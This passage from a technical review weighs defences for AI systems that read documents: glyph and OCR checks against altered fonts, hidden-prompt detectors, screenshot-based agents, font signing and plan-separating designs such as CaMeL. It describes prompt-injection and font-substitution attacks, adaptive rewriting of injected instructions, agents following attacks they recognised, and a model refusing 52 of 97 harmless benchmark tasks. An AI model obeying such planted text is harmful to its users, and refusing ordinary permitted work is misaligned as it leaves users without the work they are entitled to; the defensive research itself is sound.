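The team compared this method with whole-document OCR in three experiments. They measured accuracy on ten PDFs in which 5% to 20% of the characters had false glyphs, then on ten PDFs of one to ten pages with 30% false glyphs. In the third experiment, they timed both methods on twenty PDFs of one to twenty pages. They concluded that the glyph check was more accurate and faster. The speed result is easy to believe, because a twenty-page paper uses few characters that a five-page one doesn't. The accuracy result comes from a few files that the team made, all with far more false characters than a contract with one altered word. That difference should matter less for a glyph check than for other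 methods, because a glyph check tests a glyph that appears once as carefully as one that appears a thousand times.

The glyph check produces false alarms when a correctly displayed letter resembles another. For example, OCR software may read the Icelandic letter þ as a p. The two have different code points, so the check reports a mismatch even though the font is correct. To deal with this, Markwood and colleagues ran OCR on the font beforehand and listed the letters that the software confused, such as ã with a. The check then accepts any mismatch on the list.

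This list is a small table of confusables, compiled from an OCR program's mistakes instead of human judgement. It has the usual drawback that the program can no longer distinguish letters it now treats as equivalent. A skeleton comparison can look for those letters in the stored text, so the two checks work best together.

A glyph check also cannot detect text that an author has hidden or rearranged without changing the font. Liu and Ming tested 25 mismatches on AI services, and 16 were of this kind. For altered fonts, though, Xiong's 2025 journal version of the work still proposes a lightweight check instead of full OCR.

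### The check published with Noroboto

Tritium published the code for a simpler font check along with its tests on contracts. The program draws a fixed string of 80 characters in the font and runs OCR on the picture. The string is the sentence about the quick brown fox without its spaces, once in small letters and once in capitals, followed by the ten digits. The program then calculates a score:

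accuracy = 1 − (edit distance ÷ length of the string)

The edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one string into the other. If a font swaps the capitals M and D, the OCR software reads a D in "JUMPS" and an M in "DOG". Two replacements repair the string, so the score is 1 − 2/80 = 0.975.

A score of 97.5% would be good in most uses of OCR, but this program treats any score below 1 as a sign of a possibly deceptive font, because a single false letter can change the meaning of a contract. One misread character in a harmless font, which gives a score of 0.9875, therefore also raises an alarm. A font could fail just because its capital O looks like its zero.

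Tritium tested two fonts. Google's Noto font scored exactly 1, and a font with M and D swapped scored less. These results show the program working as intended but don't give an error rate, and the company says it can't guarantee detection.

The check covers only unaccented English letters and digits, so it ignores punctuation, currency signs and every other script. It converts everything to lowercase before comparing, so it would not detect a capital drawn as a small letter. It uses the character table inside the font file, so it would miss a PDF that combines an unaltered font with a separate false table for text extraction. It also draws each character on its own, without the shaping software that joins or replaces glyphs in ordinary text.

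Using a fixed string also causes a problem with PDFs, which often include only the part of a font that the document needs. In Wermelinger's example, the font for the sentence "His name was John" contains eleven glyphs. Such a font can't draw most of the 80 characters and would probably fail the test even if all its glyphs matched their characters. Markwood and colleagues avoid this by testing the characters that the document uses.

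### Comparing the stored text with the page

The best-tested of these checks is PhantomLint, Murray's detector of hidden prompts. It searches the stored text for passages that resemble any of ten typical phrases, such as requests for a positive review. For each suspicious passage, it finds the smallest area of the page that the passage should occupy, renders that area and runs OCR on it. It then reports any suspicious words in the stored passage that are missing from the OCR result.

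PhantomLint detected the hidden text in all 26 documents that Murray made to test nine ways of hiding it. It also found the hidden prompts in all 113 real documents that contained them, and raised no alarm on six documents whose prompts were visible. But Murray found most of the real documents by searching the web for well-known phrases, several of which are also on the detector's list. The result therefore shows that the comparison works once the detector has picked out a passage, but not how often it would pick out an unfamiliar instruction.

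Murray's test of altered fonts was also easy, since the font drew every character as a blank. A font that displayed different words should fail the comparison too, because the OCR software would not find the stored words on the page. But the detector would never examine the word "Delaware", which doesn't resemble an instruction, or the gibberish on LayerX's page.

The program raised three false alarms among the 3,257 conference papers, a rate of 0.092%, all because of OCR failures. Two involved letters outside the English alphabet, and the third involved a block of deliberately tiny print. The rate is low partly because the program runs OCR only on the few passages that look suspicious.

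A program that compared all the text would have many more chances to make mistakes. If OCR reads 99.9% of characters correctly, an unaltered paper of 50,000 characters would show about 50 differences, while a change from "Maryland" to "Delaware" adds seven. A limit high enough to accept the unaltered paper would also accept the altered contract. Comparing whole words should help, since a misreading usually produces a non-word and "Delaware" is a real word, but nobody has published error rates for such a check on altered fonts.

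PhantomLint compares words but ignores their order. That is reasonable for finding hidden prompts. It would not be enough for a page like one in Liu and Ming's collection, where the stored text contains exactly the visible words but runs down the columns when a reader would read across.

OCR can also detect text that people wouldn't notice. Tesseract, the OCR program Murray used, could read almost-white letters on a white page, so they counted as visible. To fix this, Murray blurred low-contrast areas before running OCR. Any such check depends on a guess about human eyesight that will be wrong for some readers and some screens.

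### What rendering costs

PhantomLint took an average of 68 seconds per conference paper on a 2021 laptop. Liu and Ming found that rendering a PDF and running OCR on it took more than 20 seconds, while their own scanner, which inspects the file's structure without rendering it, took less than 0.3 seconds. At Liu and Ming's speeds, one machine would need less than 3.5 days to scan the structure of a million files, but more than 231 days to render them and run OCR. A large company can finish sooner by using many machines, but it still has to pay for the same amount of computing.

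The scanner's rules detected all 25 of Liu and Ming's mismatches, but Liu and Ming wrote the rules for those same 25, so the result doesn't show how well the scanner would detect others. Wermelinger's talk gives a similar ranking, based on an engineer's estimates rather than measurements. It rates a simple checker for known tricks as low in cost and fast, and rendering with OCR as very high in cost and very slow.

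OCR takes time, and Tritium points out that it also discards the layout information in a Word file, so the software has to work out the structure again from the picture and may no longer be able to suggest edits in the document itself.

### Honest files that fail

A mismatch between the stored text and the page is often harmless. Wermelinger calls invisible content "omnipresent" in PDFs. A scanned document usually consists of a photograph of each page with an invisible layer of text behind it, which comes from an OCR program and includes its mistakes. Accessible documents can contain replacement text that a screen reader speaks instead of what the page shows. Other PDFs have missing or incomplete character tables, so software may extract nonsense from a page that looks perfect.

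Icon fonts draw a small picture, such as an envelope or a shopping basket, for a private-use code or even an ordinary letter. OCR can't read an envelope as the letter stored in the file, so a strict glyph check will flag the font even though the font deceives nobody.

In 2026 designers added a new group of honest mismatches by releasing fonts meant to confuse AI companies' scrapers, the programs that collect web pages for training. TechSpot's *This free font can trick AI scrapers into swallowing gibberish* (2026) describes ShieldFont, from a Brazilian studio and a Danish type foundry. The page's stored text replaces about a quarter of the words with others of the same grammatical type, and the font uses a standard glyph-replacement feature to show readers the real words. In the studio's own tests, 55.8% of the stored passages no longer made the original factual claim.

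A check that draws letters one at a time would probably miss ShieldFont, because the font substitutes whole words. But the stored text contains a clue. When the studio ran shielded passages through a filter that selects educational text for AI training, only about one in ten of those that had passed before shielding still passed.

*Sans AI* (MacWright, 2026) examines a browser extension from RMIT, an Australian university. The extension's version for web pages stores the visible text as private-use characters and supplies a font to display them. It also adds a hidden instruction for AI systems not to read the text and to inform the user that the author has withheld consent. A detector would correctly find an altered font and a hidden instruction on the same page, although the page's author only wants AI systems to leave the text alone.

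ShieldFont and Sans AI both work against text extraction but fail against OCR. TechSpot notes that a screenshot of a ShieldFont page is enough to recover the real words. Both products also harm blind readers, because screen readers use the stored text. ShieldFont has an experimental feature to give blind readers the real words, while MacWright concludes that Sans AI excludes them.

An alarm on such a page is false if it is meant to accuse the author, but correct if it is meant to warn that the stored text is unreliable. An assistant that ignored the warning could give its user a false answer. If the assistant instead reads the page with OCR, it protects its user by defeating what the author was trying to do.

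### When deception is rare

When few files are deceptive, even a low rate of false alarms can produce far more false alarms than correct detections. Suppose a service checks a million files, of which ten are deceptive. Its check detects 99% of the deceptive files and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

- Of the 10 deceptive files, it flags 9.9 on average.
- Of the 999,990 honest files, it flags about 10,000.

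The service receives roughly 10,010 alerts, and about one in a thousand is right. In general, if p is the share of deceptive files, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are right is

dp ÷ (dp + f(1 − p)).

Ten in a million is a plausible figure. Khodayari and colleagues found instructions to AI systems on about eight in every million web addresses, and many of those were harmless notices. Altered fonts are presumably much rarer.

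With PhantomLint's false-alarm rate of 0.092%, the same million files would still produce about 920 false alerts. For half the alerts to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000, and a test on 3,257 papers is much too small to demonstrate that. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would add only a tenth of one true alert.

A much larger share of alerts would be right where deception is common. If one file in a hundred were deceptive, half of the original check's alerts would be right. A company that examines only documents from people with a reason to cheat may be closer to this case than a search engine is.

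The response to an alert matters just as much. If a person has to investigate each one, 10,000 false alerts make the check useless, and if the service blocks the flagged files, it turns away 10,000 innocent authors. But if software renders each flagged file and reads it with OCR, 10,010 alerts at 20 seconds each take about 56 hours of computing, and users notice at most a short delay. A fast, inaccurate check could therefore be useful for choosing which files to render, though the files it missed would still get through.

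### Misleading the OCR software

Every defence so far depends on OCR reading what a person would read. Song and Shmatikov (2018), in *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*, showed that an attacker can prevent this. They slightly altered pictures of printed words so that Tesseract read the opposite word, for example "fire" for "hire", while a person could still easily read the original. They tried 120 words in each of 16 common font styles, and in most styles Tesseract read more than 90% of the words as their opposites. They used the same method on whole documents to change the dates, times and names that Tesseract read.

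Song and Shmatikov's method required complete knowledge of the OCR program, including its internal parameters. They also had to prepare each picture for a specific document, because the program's reading of a word depends on the words around it. The pictures did not work on other OCR programs, one of which first turns every pixel black or white and so removes nearly all of the changes. Printing and scanning would also have made most of the altered pictures ineffective.

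The experiment is dated because it used an early test version of Tesseract 4, but it is still a reason not to treat OCR output as proof of what a page shows. Defenders do have some advantages, because they render the page themselves and can keep their choice of resolution and OCR program secret.

The newer concern is AI models that look at the page directly. *SnapGuard* (2026), a study of web agents that work only from screenshots, lists two ways to attack them. An attacker can change pixels in ways a person would not notice, as Song and Shmatikov did, or write an instruction on the page where the agent will see it.

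### Agents that read screenshots

A model that reads only the picture of a page avoids the deception that an altered font makes possible, because it receives the same words as the reader. It might also recognise harmful directions like those on LayerX's page. Luo and colleagues therefore recommend that software interpret the rendered page when security matters.

The protection works only if every part of the system uses the picture. *CrackedPDFs* points out that a check based on OCR alone may miss content hidden inside a PDF. That content can't affect a model that never receives it, but it can affect a program that extracts text from the file after the check has passed it.

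Instructions that anyone can see are still a problem, and they now reach the model as pixels. The largest test of this is *BrowseSafe++*, by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), some of them researchers at the AI company Perplexity. It uses 38,675 pairs of web pages that are identical except that one page contains a planted instruction. In 32,187 pairs, the instruction came from a real website that a working browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. Each page exists as a screenshot and in three text forms, and the team checked that the instruction appears in all four, so none of the instructions depends on being hidden from the reader.

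The team then tested whether four general models and a small detector it had trained for the task could identify the planted instructions from screenshots alone. The detection rates below are calculated from the accuracy and false-alarm rates that Chen and colleagues report, given that half of the pages contained an instruction.

| Detector | Pages with an instruction that it flagged | Clean pages that it wrongly flagged |
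|---|---|---|
| Detector trained for the task | 93% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 28% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64% | 34% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25% | 7% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 23% | 12% |

Some models' scores fell much more than others' when they were given screenshots instead of text. On a combined measure of detection and false alarms, where 100 is perfect, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite fell from 83 on its best text format to 79 on screenshots, while GPT-5.4 nano fell from 78 to 38. The four general models tested on screenshots are all small or inexpensive, and the team didn't test the strongest models this way. On text, the best general model, GPT-6 Astra, scored about 91 but flagged 14% to 15% of the clean pages.

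With a 6% false alarm rate, even the trained detector would flag about 60,000 of every million honest pages. The rate in ordinary browsing could be lower, because the team started from pages that a filter or keyword list had already picked out as suspicious, and the clean versions of those pages may look more like attacks than the average web page does.

A model may also follow an instruction that it can recognise as an attack. The team gave 15 models a normal task on pages with planted instructions, and separately asked them to classify the text of those pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an instruction, it had flagged that instruction as an attack when classifying the text. So even an agent that can see everything its user sees needs something outside the model to act on the warning.

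The instructions as found on the web succeeded in 0.5% to 4% of 1,024 tasks on seven agents. When software rewrote them in response to each agent's behaviour, with up to 64 attempts per task, the rate rose to 31% for Claude Sonnet 5, 65% for GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% for the other five. The software could change an instruction's wording, format and position on the page, and it did not need an altered font.

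## Restricting fonts, sources and actions

Character checks and rendering checks are meant to detect deception. An allow-list instead blocks everything that nobody has approved, including new tricks but also many legitimate items. An AI system that reads documents could use an allow-list for the fonts it accepts, the sources it reads or the actions it takes.

### Ignoring fonts or accepting known ones

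The strictest font rule is to ignore any font embedded in a document and display the text in one the program already has. In *Every Signature is Broken*, Rohlmann, Mladenov and colleagues (2023) tested several attacks on signed office documents. The attack that used fonts failed in OnlyOffice because the program doesn't support embedded fonts.

The rule makes a person see the same words that an AI system already extracts. LayerX's page would have displayed gibberish instead of harmful directions, and Tritium's contract would have displayed "Delaware", which a lawyer might have noticed. But the rule would also break icons on legitimate web pages, and it could make some PDFs unreadable because their character codes mean nothing without the embedded font.

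A list of known fonts would let software accept popular fonts. The software could compute a fingerprint of each font file and compare it with the fingerprints of fonts that somebody had already examined. But legitimate copies of a font often differ. PDFs often include only part of a font, so the same font can produce a different file in each document. The W3C, which sets standards for the web, warns of a similar problem with its compressed font format, WOFF2. Two programs that unpack the same WOFF2 file may produce files with different bytes, although the letters look the same. A list would therefore have to identify web fonts in their compressed form, and it would be of little use for PDFs. Like Tritium's font check, it would also miss a false extraction table in a PDF.

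### The attempt to sign fonts

Digital signatures seem to avoid the need for an endless list, because the software only has to know which font makers to trust. The maker signs the file with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the file has not changed since. Microsoft's font specification has long included a place for this signature, called the DSIG table. According to the specification, enforcement is up to administrators, and anyone can get the necessary certificate free or very cheaply.

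Hardly anyone enforced font signing. Kuettel (2014), writing to the W3C's web-fonts group, quotes a summary of the complaints by Vladimir Levantovsky of the font company Monotype. No application checked a font's signature before using the font, and many people thought signatures did harm by creating a false sense of security. WOFF2 then made signatures impossible to keep, because its compression changes the font file in ways that invalidate them. The standard therefore requires software to remove the signature before compressing the font.

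On 14 January 2019, after a news report about phishers who used a web font as a cipher, Levantovsky (2019) asked the group whether it had been "too optimistic" in dismissing signatures. Jonathan Kew, an editor of the first WOFF standard, replied in *How can you tell when a web font technology gone mainstream?* (Kew, 2019) that a signature would have made no difference, because the phisher could have signed the font. Kew added that there were already countless ways to disguise a page's source. A font that could change the browser's own display of addresses would be different, but Kew would regard that as a fault in the browser. Holbrook (2019), of Apple, agreed that a signature is "only a clue to provenance, not intent".

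Kew and Holbrook were right about what a signature proves. If a font maker gives code 97, the code for "a", the shape of a "b" and signs the file, the signature is valid, because the check only compares the file's bytes with the signed ones. Signatures could still help software that trusted only a few established makers, since those makers have a reputation to lose. But this would be another allow-list, and someone would have to decide which makers to include.

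Levantovsky had also asked whether the standard's security section needed an update. The security appendix in the 2024 version of the WOFF2 standard doesn't mention misleading glyphs. It does address the case that would have worried Kew, stating that the format gives a website no control over the browser's own interface. For more on security, it refers readers to a general document on fonts from February 2017, nearly two years before Levantovsky's question.

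Opinion then moved further against signatures. Dowling (2020), who had helped write the table's original specification, said in *DSIG spec issue* that nobody checked signatures thoroughly and that they had become "security theater". In the same discussion, Levantovsky (2020) proposed to "deprecate DSIG once and for all". Microsoft's specification still describes the table. According to Font Bakery's *Does the font have a DSIG table?*, Office 2013 and earlier applied some font features only if the font had a signature, but they accepted a fake one.

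### Fonts changed after signing

Signing a whole document should bind its text to its appearance if the signature covers everything that affects the appearance. Rohlmann and colleagues found that signatures in Microsoft Office files didn't cover everything. In their font-based attack, the attacker prepares a harmless-looking document, gets a trusted person to sign it, and then changes fonts that the signature doesn't cover. The page then displays different text, but Office still reports a valid signature.

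This worked in all five Windows versions tested, from Office 2013 to Office 365. One of the program's menus described the signature as partial but gave the reader no way to see which parts it covered. The Mac versions never checked the signature.

In the simplest case, the text's appearance changes after the signer approves it, but the stored text does not. An AI system that extracted the text would then read the approved wording, while a person looking at the screen would read something else. Whether the system or the person is deceived depends on when the font changes and who looked at the page before that.

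Microsoft acknowledged the flaws and paid a reward, but as of 2022 it had decided that they did not need immediate attention. The researchers proposed that the signature should cover the file's entire internal list of components, so that nobody could add or replace a font unnoticed after signing. This would not expose a font that was already false when the signer signed, because a signature can only prove that nothing has changed since.

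### Approved sources and their visitors

A list of approved sites or files limits who can put text in front of the model. An attacker who can't publish on a listed site can't reach the model through the web, however well the text is disguised. Such a list suits a company assistant that answers questions from the company's own manuals. It is much less useful to a lawyer, who has to read documents the other side wrote.

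A list of sites also doesn't distinguish between the different people who write on each site. Any list that included GitHub would have allowed the instruction that Nakibly and Babo found on the Gemini CLI project's page, where strangers can post. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentDyn* that an instruction in a site's own interface is generally more reliable than one in a user's review, and that attackers can buy advertising space on sites they don't control.

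Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, measured the effect on WASP, a benchmark with simulated versions of GitLab and the discussion site Reddit. Its 84 cases place hostile instructions in forum posts and GitLab issues (users' reports of problems). With four OpenAI models, all now old, the instructions diverted ordinary agents in 14.6% to 29.2% of the GitLab cases and 36.1% to 61.1% of the Reddit cases. These figures include cases where the agent abandoned the user's task without achieving the attacker's aim.

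The researchers then treated each site's buttons and menus as trusted and everything its users had written as untrusted. The agent received a placeholder instead of each post, and no attack succeeded. With every model, the agent also completed at least as many tasks as before. But the tasks were to post a comment or vote for a post, which an agent can do without reading what anyone wrote. An agent that has to summarise a discussion can't avoid reading it. Somebody also has to label the parts of every site, and the researchers did this for only two sites.

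### Separating the plan from the text

An instruction hidden by an altered font, or by anything else, matters much less if text from outside can't choose an agent's actions. CaMeL, a design Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, applies this principle. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to use two language models, one that acts and one that reads.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find the notes of a meeting and email a summary to a colleague. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, and *CaMeLoT* (2026) describe how the system would handle such a request:

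1. A planning model receives the request and a description of the available tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program that finds the notes, has them summarised and sends the summary.
2. An interpreter runs the program and stores the notes in a variable whose contents the planning model never sees.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the notes and writes the summary.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. Before every use of a tool, it applies the developer's rules to these records and allows or refuses the action.

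An instruction in the notes to email a stranger can spoil the summary, but it can't add a second email, because the planning model finished the program before anyone opened the notes. If the program takes the colleague's address from the notes, though, an attacker can change the address without adding any action. In step 4, a rule can then block the email if it would send private data to someone who isn't entitled to read it.

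None of these steps depends on how the text looks or how the attacker worded it. This gives them a large advantage over input filters, for hidden and visible instructions alike.

### Measured security

Researchers usually test such designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated email, banking, messaging and travel systems. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL eliminated nearly all attacks on this benchmark in its original evaluation, with comparable task performance.

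In the newest test, Peters-Gill and colleagues divided each AgentDojo system among several agents. An orchestrating agent received the user's request and delegated parts of it to specialists. The researchers ran 949 attacks per model in each of three conditions. The table shows how many succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Extended CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
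| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

All the attacks that got past ordinary CaMeL did so when one agent gave work to another. The orchestrating agent had copied text from a web page into its request, and the next agent treated the whole request as coming from its user. The extended version sends such text through a separate channel that the receiving agent's planning model can't read.

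The low figures without CaMeL may overstate how well the models resist attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite completed only 28% of the ordinary tasks, so it may have been too weak to carry out many attacks. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack here, but attacks often succeeded against it in the *BrowseSafe++* test, where software could rewrite the instructions. An undefended model's score therefore depends heavily on how good the attacks are.

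CaMeL's protection doesn't depend on that, but it does require correct software. Peters-Gill and colleagues report a criticism by Garby and others that the interpreter can miss some indirect influences and treat a value as trusted when untrusted text helped determine it. Peters-Gill and colleagues also ran their tests without any of the rules in step 4, so the results measure only the effect of separating the two models.

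### Lost usefulness

The same researchers evaluated CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, which tests teams of agents on managing industrial equipment. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The extended version reduced it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest.

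Most of the failures happened because a plan that a model writes in advance can't include a step whose need becomes clear only later. If a file is missing, an ordinary agent can look elsewhere, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already provides for that case. In other failures, one agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates, and the program used that data.

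AgentDyn shows that this problem can be severe. Li and colleagues found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan, so they wrote 60 that all do. Each new task also contains a helpful instruction from an outside source, such as a notice to log in before paying. They tested four designs that limit an agent's actions, and the table gives the results with GPT-4o.

| Design | How it limits actions | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
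|---|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Tool Filter | Chooses the permitted tools at the start | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| Progent | Sets and updates permissions for each tool | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | Plans first, then checks departures from the plan | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | Fixes the program at the start | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL also completed no tasks with the other three models. Its zero for attacks therefore means little, since an agent that does nothing is perfectly secure. It completed no tasks because the benchmark consists entirely of work that its fixed plans can't handle, while AgentDojo has almost no such work. In a real job, CaMeL's usefulness will fall between its results on these two benchmarks, depending on how much of the job an agent can plan in advance.

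Some designers accept this loss openly. Willison quotes a 2025 paper on design patterns for secure agents, which says the patterns "explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks". Users of a booking agent that can only search for flights and reserve one may never miss other actions.

### Asking the user

When a task requires something an agent's permissions don't allow, the agent can ask for approval instead of failing. Li and colleagues told the agents to finish every task without asking for confirmation, so their results don't show how the designs perform when agents can ask.

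Kolluri and colleagues counted how often agents asked for approval on AgentDojo. Many commercial agents ask before every action with consequences. With OpenAI's o3-mini, such an agent completed 24.3% of the tasks without asking. An agent that tracked which data was untrusted and took the rules into account when planning completed 59.1%, and needed up to 2.9 times fewer approvals overall. They argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to secure designs because they credited undefended agents with tasks for which a careful user would have had to approve several steps.

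Asking users fewer questions matters because people stop reading them when there are too many. Kolluri and colleagues cite research on this confirmation fatigue, but for their own figures they assume that users always approve harmless actions and stop hostile ones. Their agent reduces the burden further by letting a user approve a piece of text once. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can endorse the email instead of approving ten actions. The agent must then read the same text the user approved, so the approval window has to show the stored text in a font that the program has chosen.

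### False answers

The main objection to limits on actions is that they do not stop false information. If a lawyer asks which state's law governs a contract, the agent needs only the tool that opens the file. In CaMeL, the model without tools reads "Delaware" in the stored text, and the lawyer receives the wrong answer even though the system has enforced every rule. Such limits would not have stopped the slogans and political opinions that Xiong and colleagues planted, nor would they have stopped the inflated scores for research papers.

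False information can also lead to wrong actions. An agent may legitimately plan to pay an invoice if it is due, so a false date can trigger a payment that the plan allows. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that false data in user-written content succeeded up to 50.0% of the time against defences that held the success rate of planted instructions to between 0.0% and 0.7%. They also found that deployed browsing and coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were vulnerable.

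Limiting a model's actions limits the damage an attack can do. In the email experiment by Xiong and colleagues, the model sent an email that gave the attacker the user's phone number. A plan written before the model read the document would not have included that email. The attacker could still have corrupted the answer on the screen, but the user would have had a chance to doubt it.

The reply is convincing for theft and sabotage, but weaker when the answer itself can cause the harm. A company that signs a contract because of a wrong summary may lose more than it would from a stolen phone number, and the assistants that approved LayerX's page did harm by giving advice. Limiting actions therefore can't replace comparing the stored text with the page.

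### The comparison with domain names

Allow-lists for domain names work as well as they do because a few registries and browser makers maintain them for everyone, and because browsers have Punycode as a safe fallback. The other lists lack at least one of these advantages.

| List | Who keeps it | Who pays for refusals | Safe fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain names | Registries and browser makers | Owners of honest names that resemble others | Show the name as Punycode |
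| Fonts | Nobody yet | Designers, and readers who need unusual symbols | Show the stored text in a standard font |
| Sources | Each organisation that runs an AI system | Users with unanswered questions, and small sites | Give the user a link to open |
| Actions | The developer of each agent | Users with unfinished tasks | Ask the user |

Font files could include signatures for years, but no major program refused unsigned fonts, so font makers had little reason to sign properly. A browser maker could change that by refusing unsigned web fonts, but this would make many legitimate pages display badly, and users would blame the browser.

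Developers have a better reason to limit actions, because a hijacked agent harms their own customers. But the limits also inconvenience those customers, who notice an unfinished task more easily than an attack that the limits prevented. This will tempt developers to loosen the limits. Chrome's makers face less of this pressure, because most people never visit an address that Chrome shows as Punycode.

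Displaying Punycode also requires no decision from the user, unlike a request for approval, which people pay less attention to each time they see one. When an AI system encounters an unknown font, the closest equivalent is to render the page and read it with OCR. This delays the task briefly but requires no approval.
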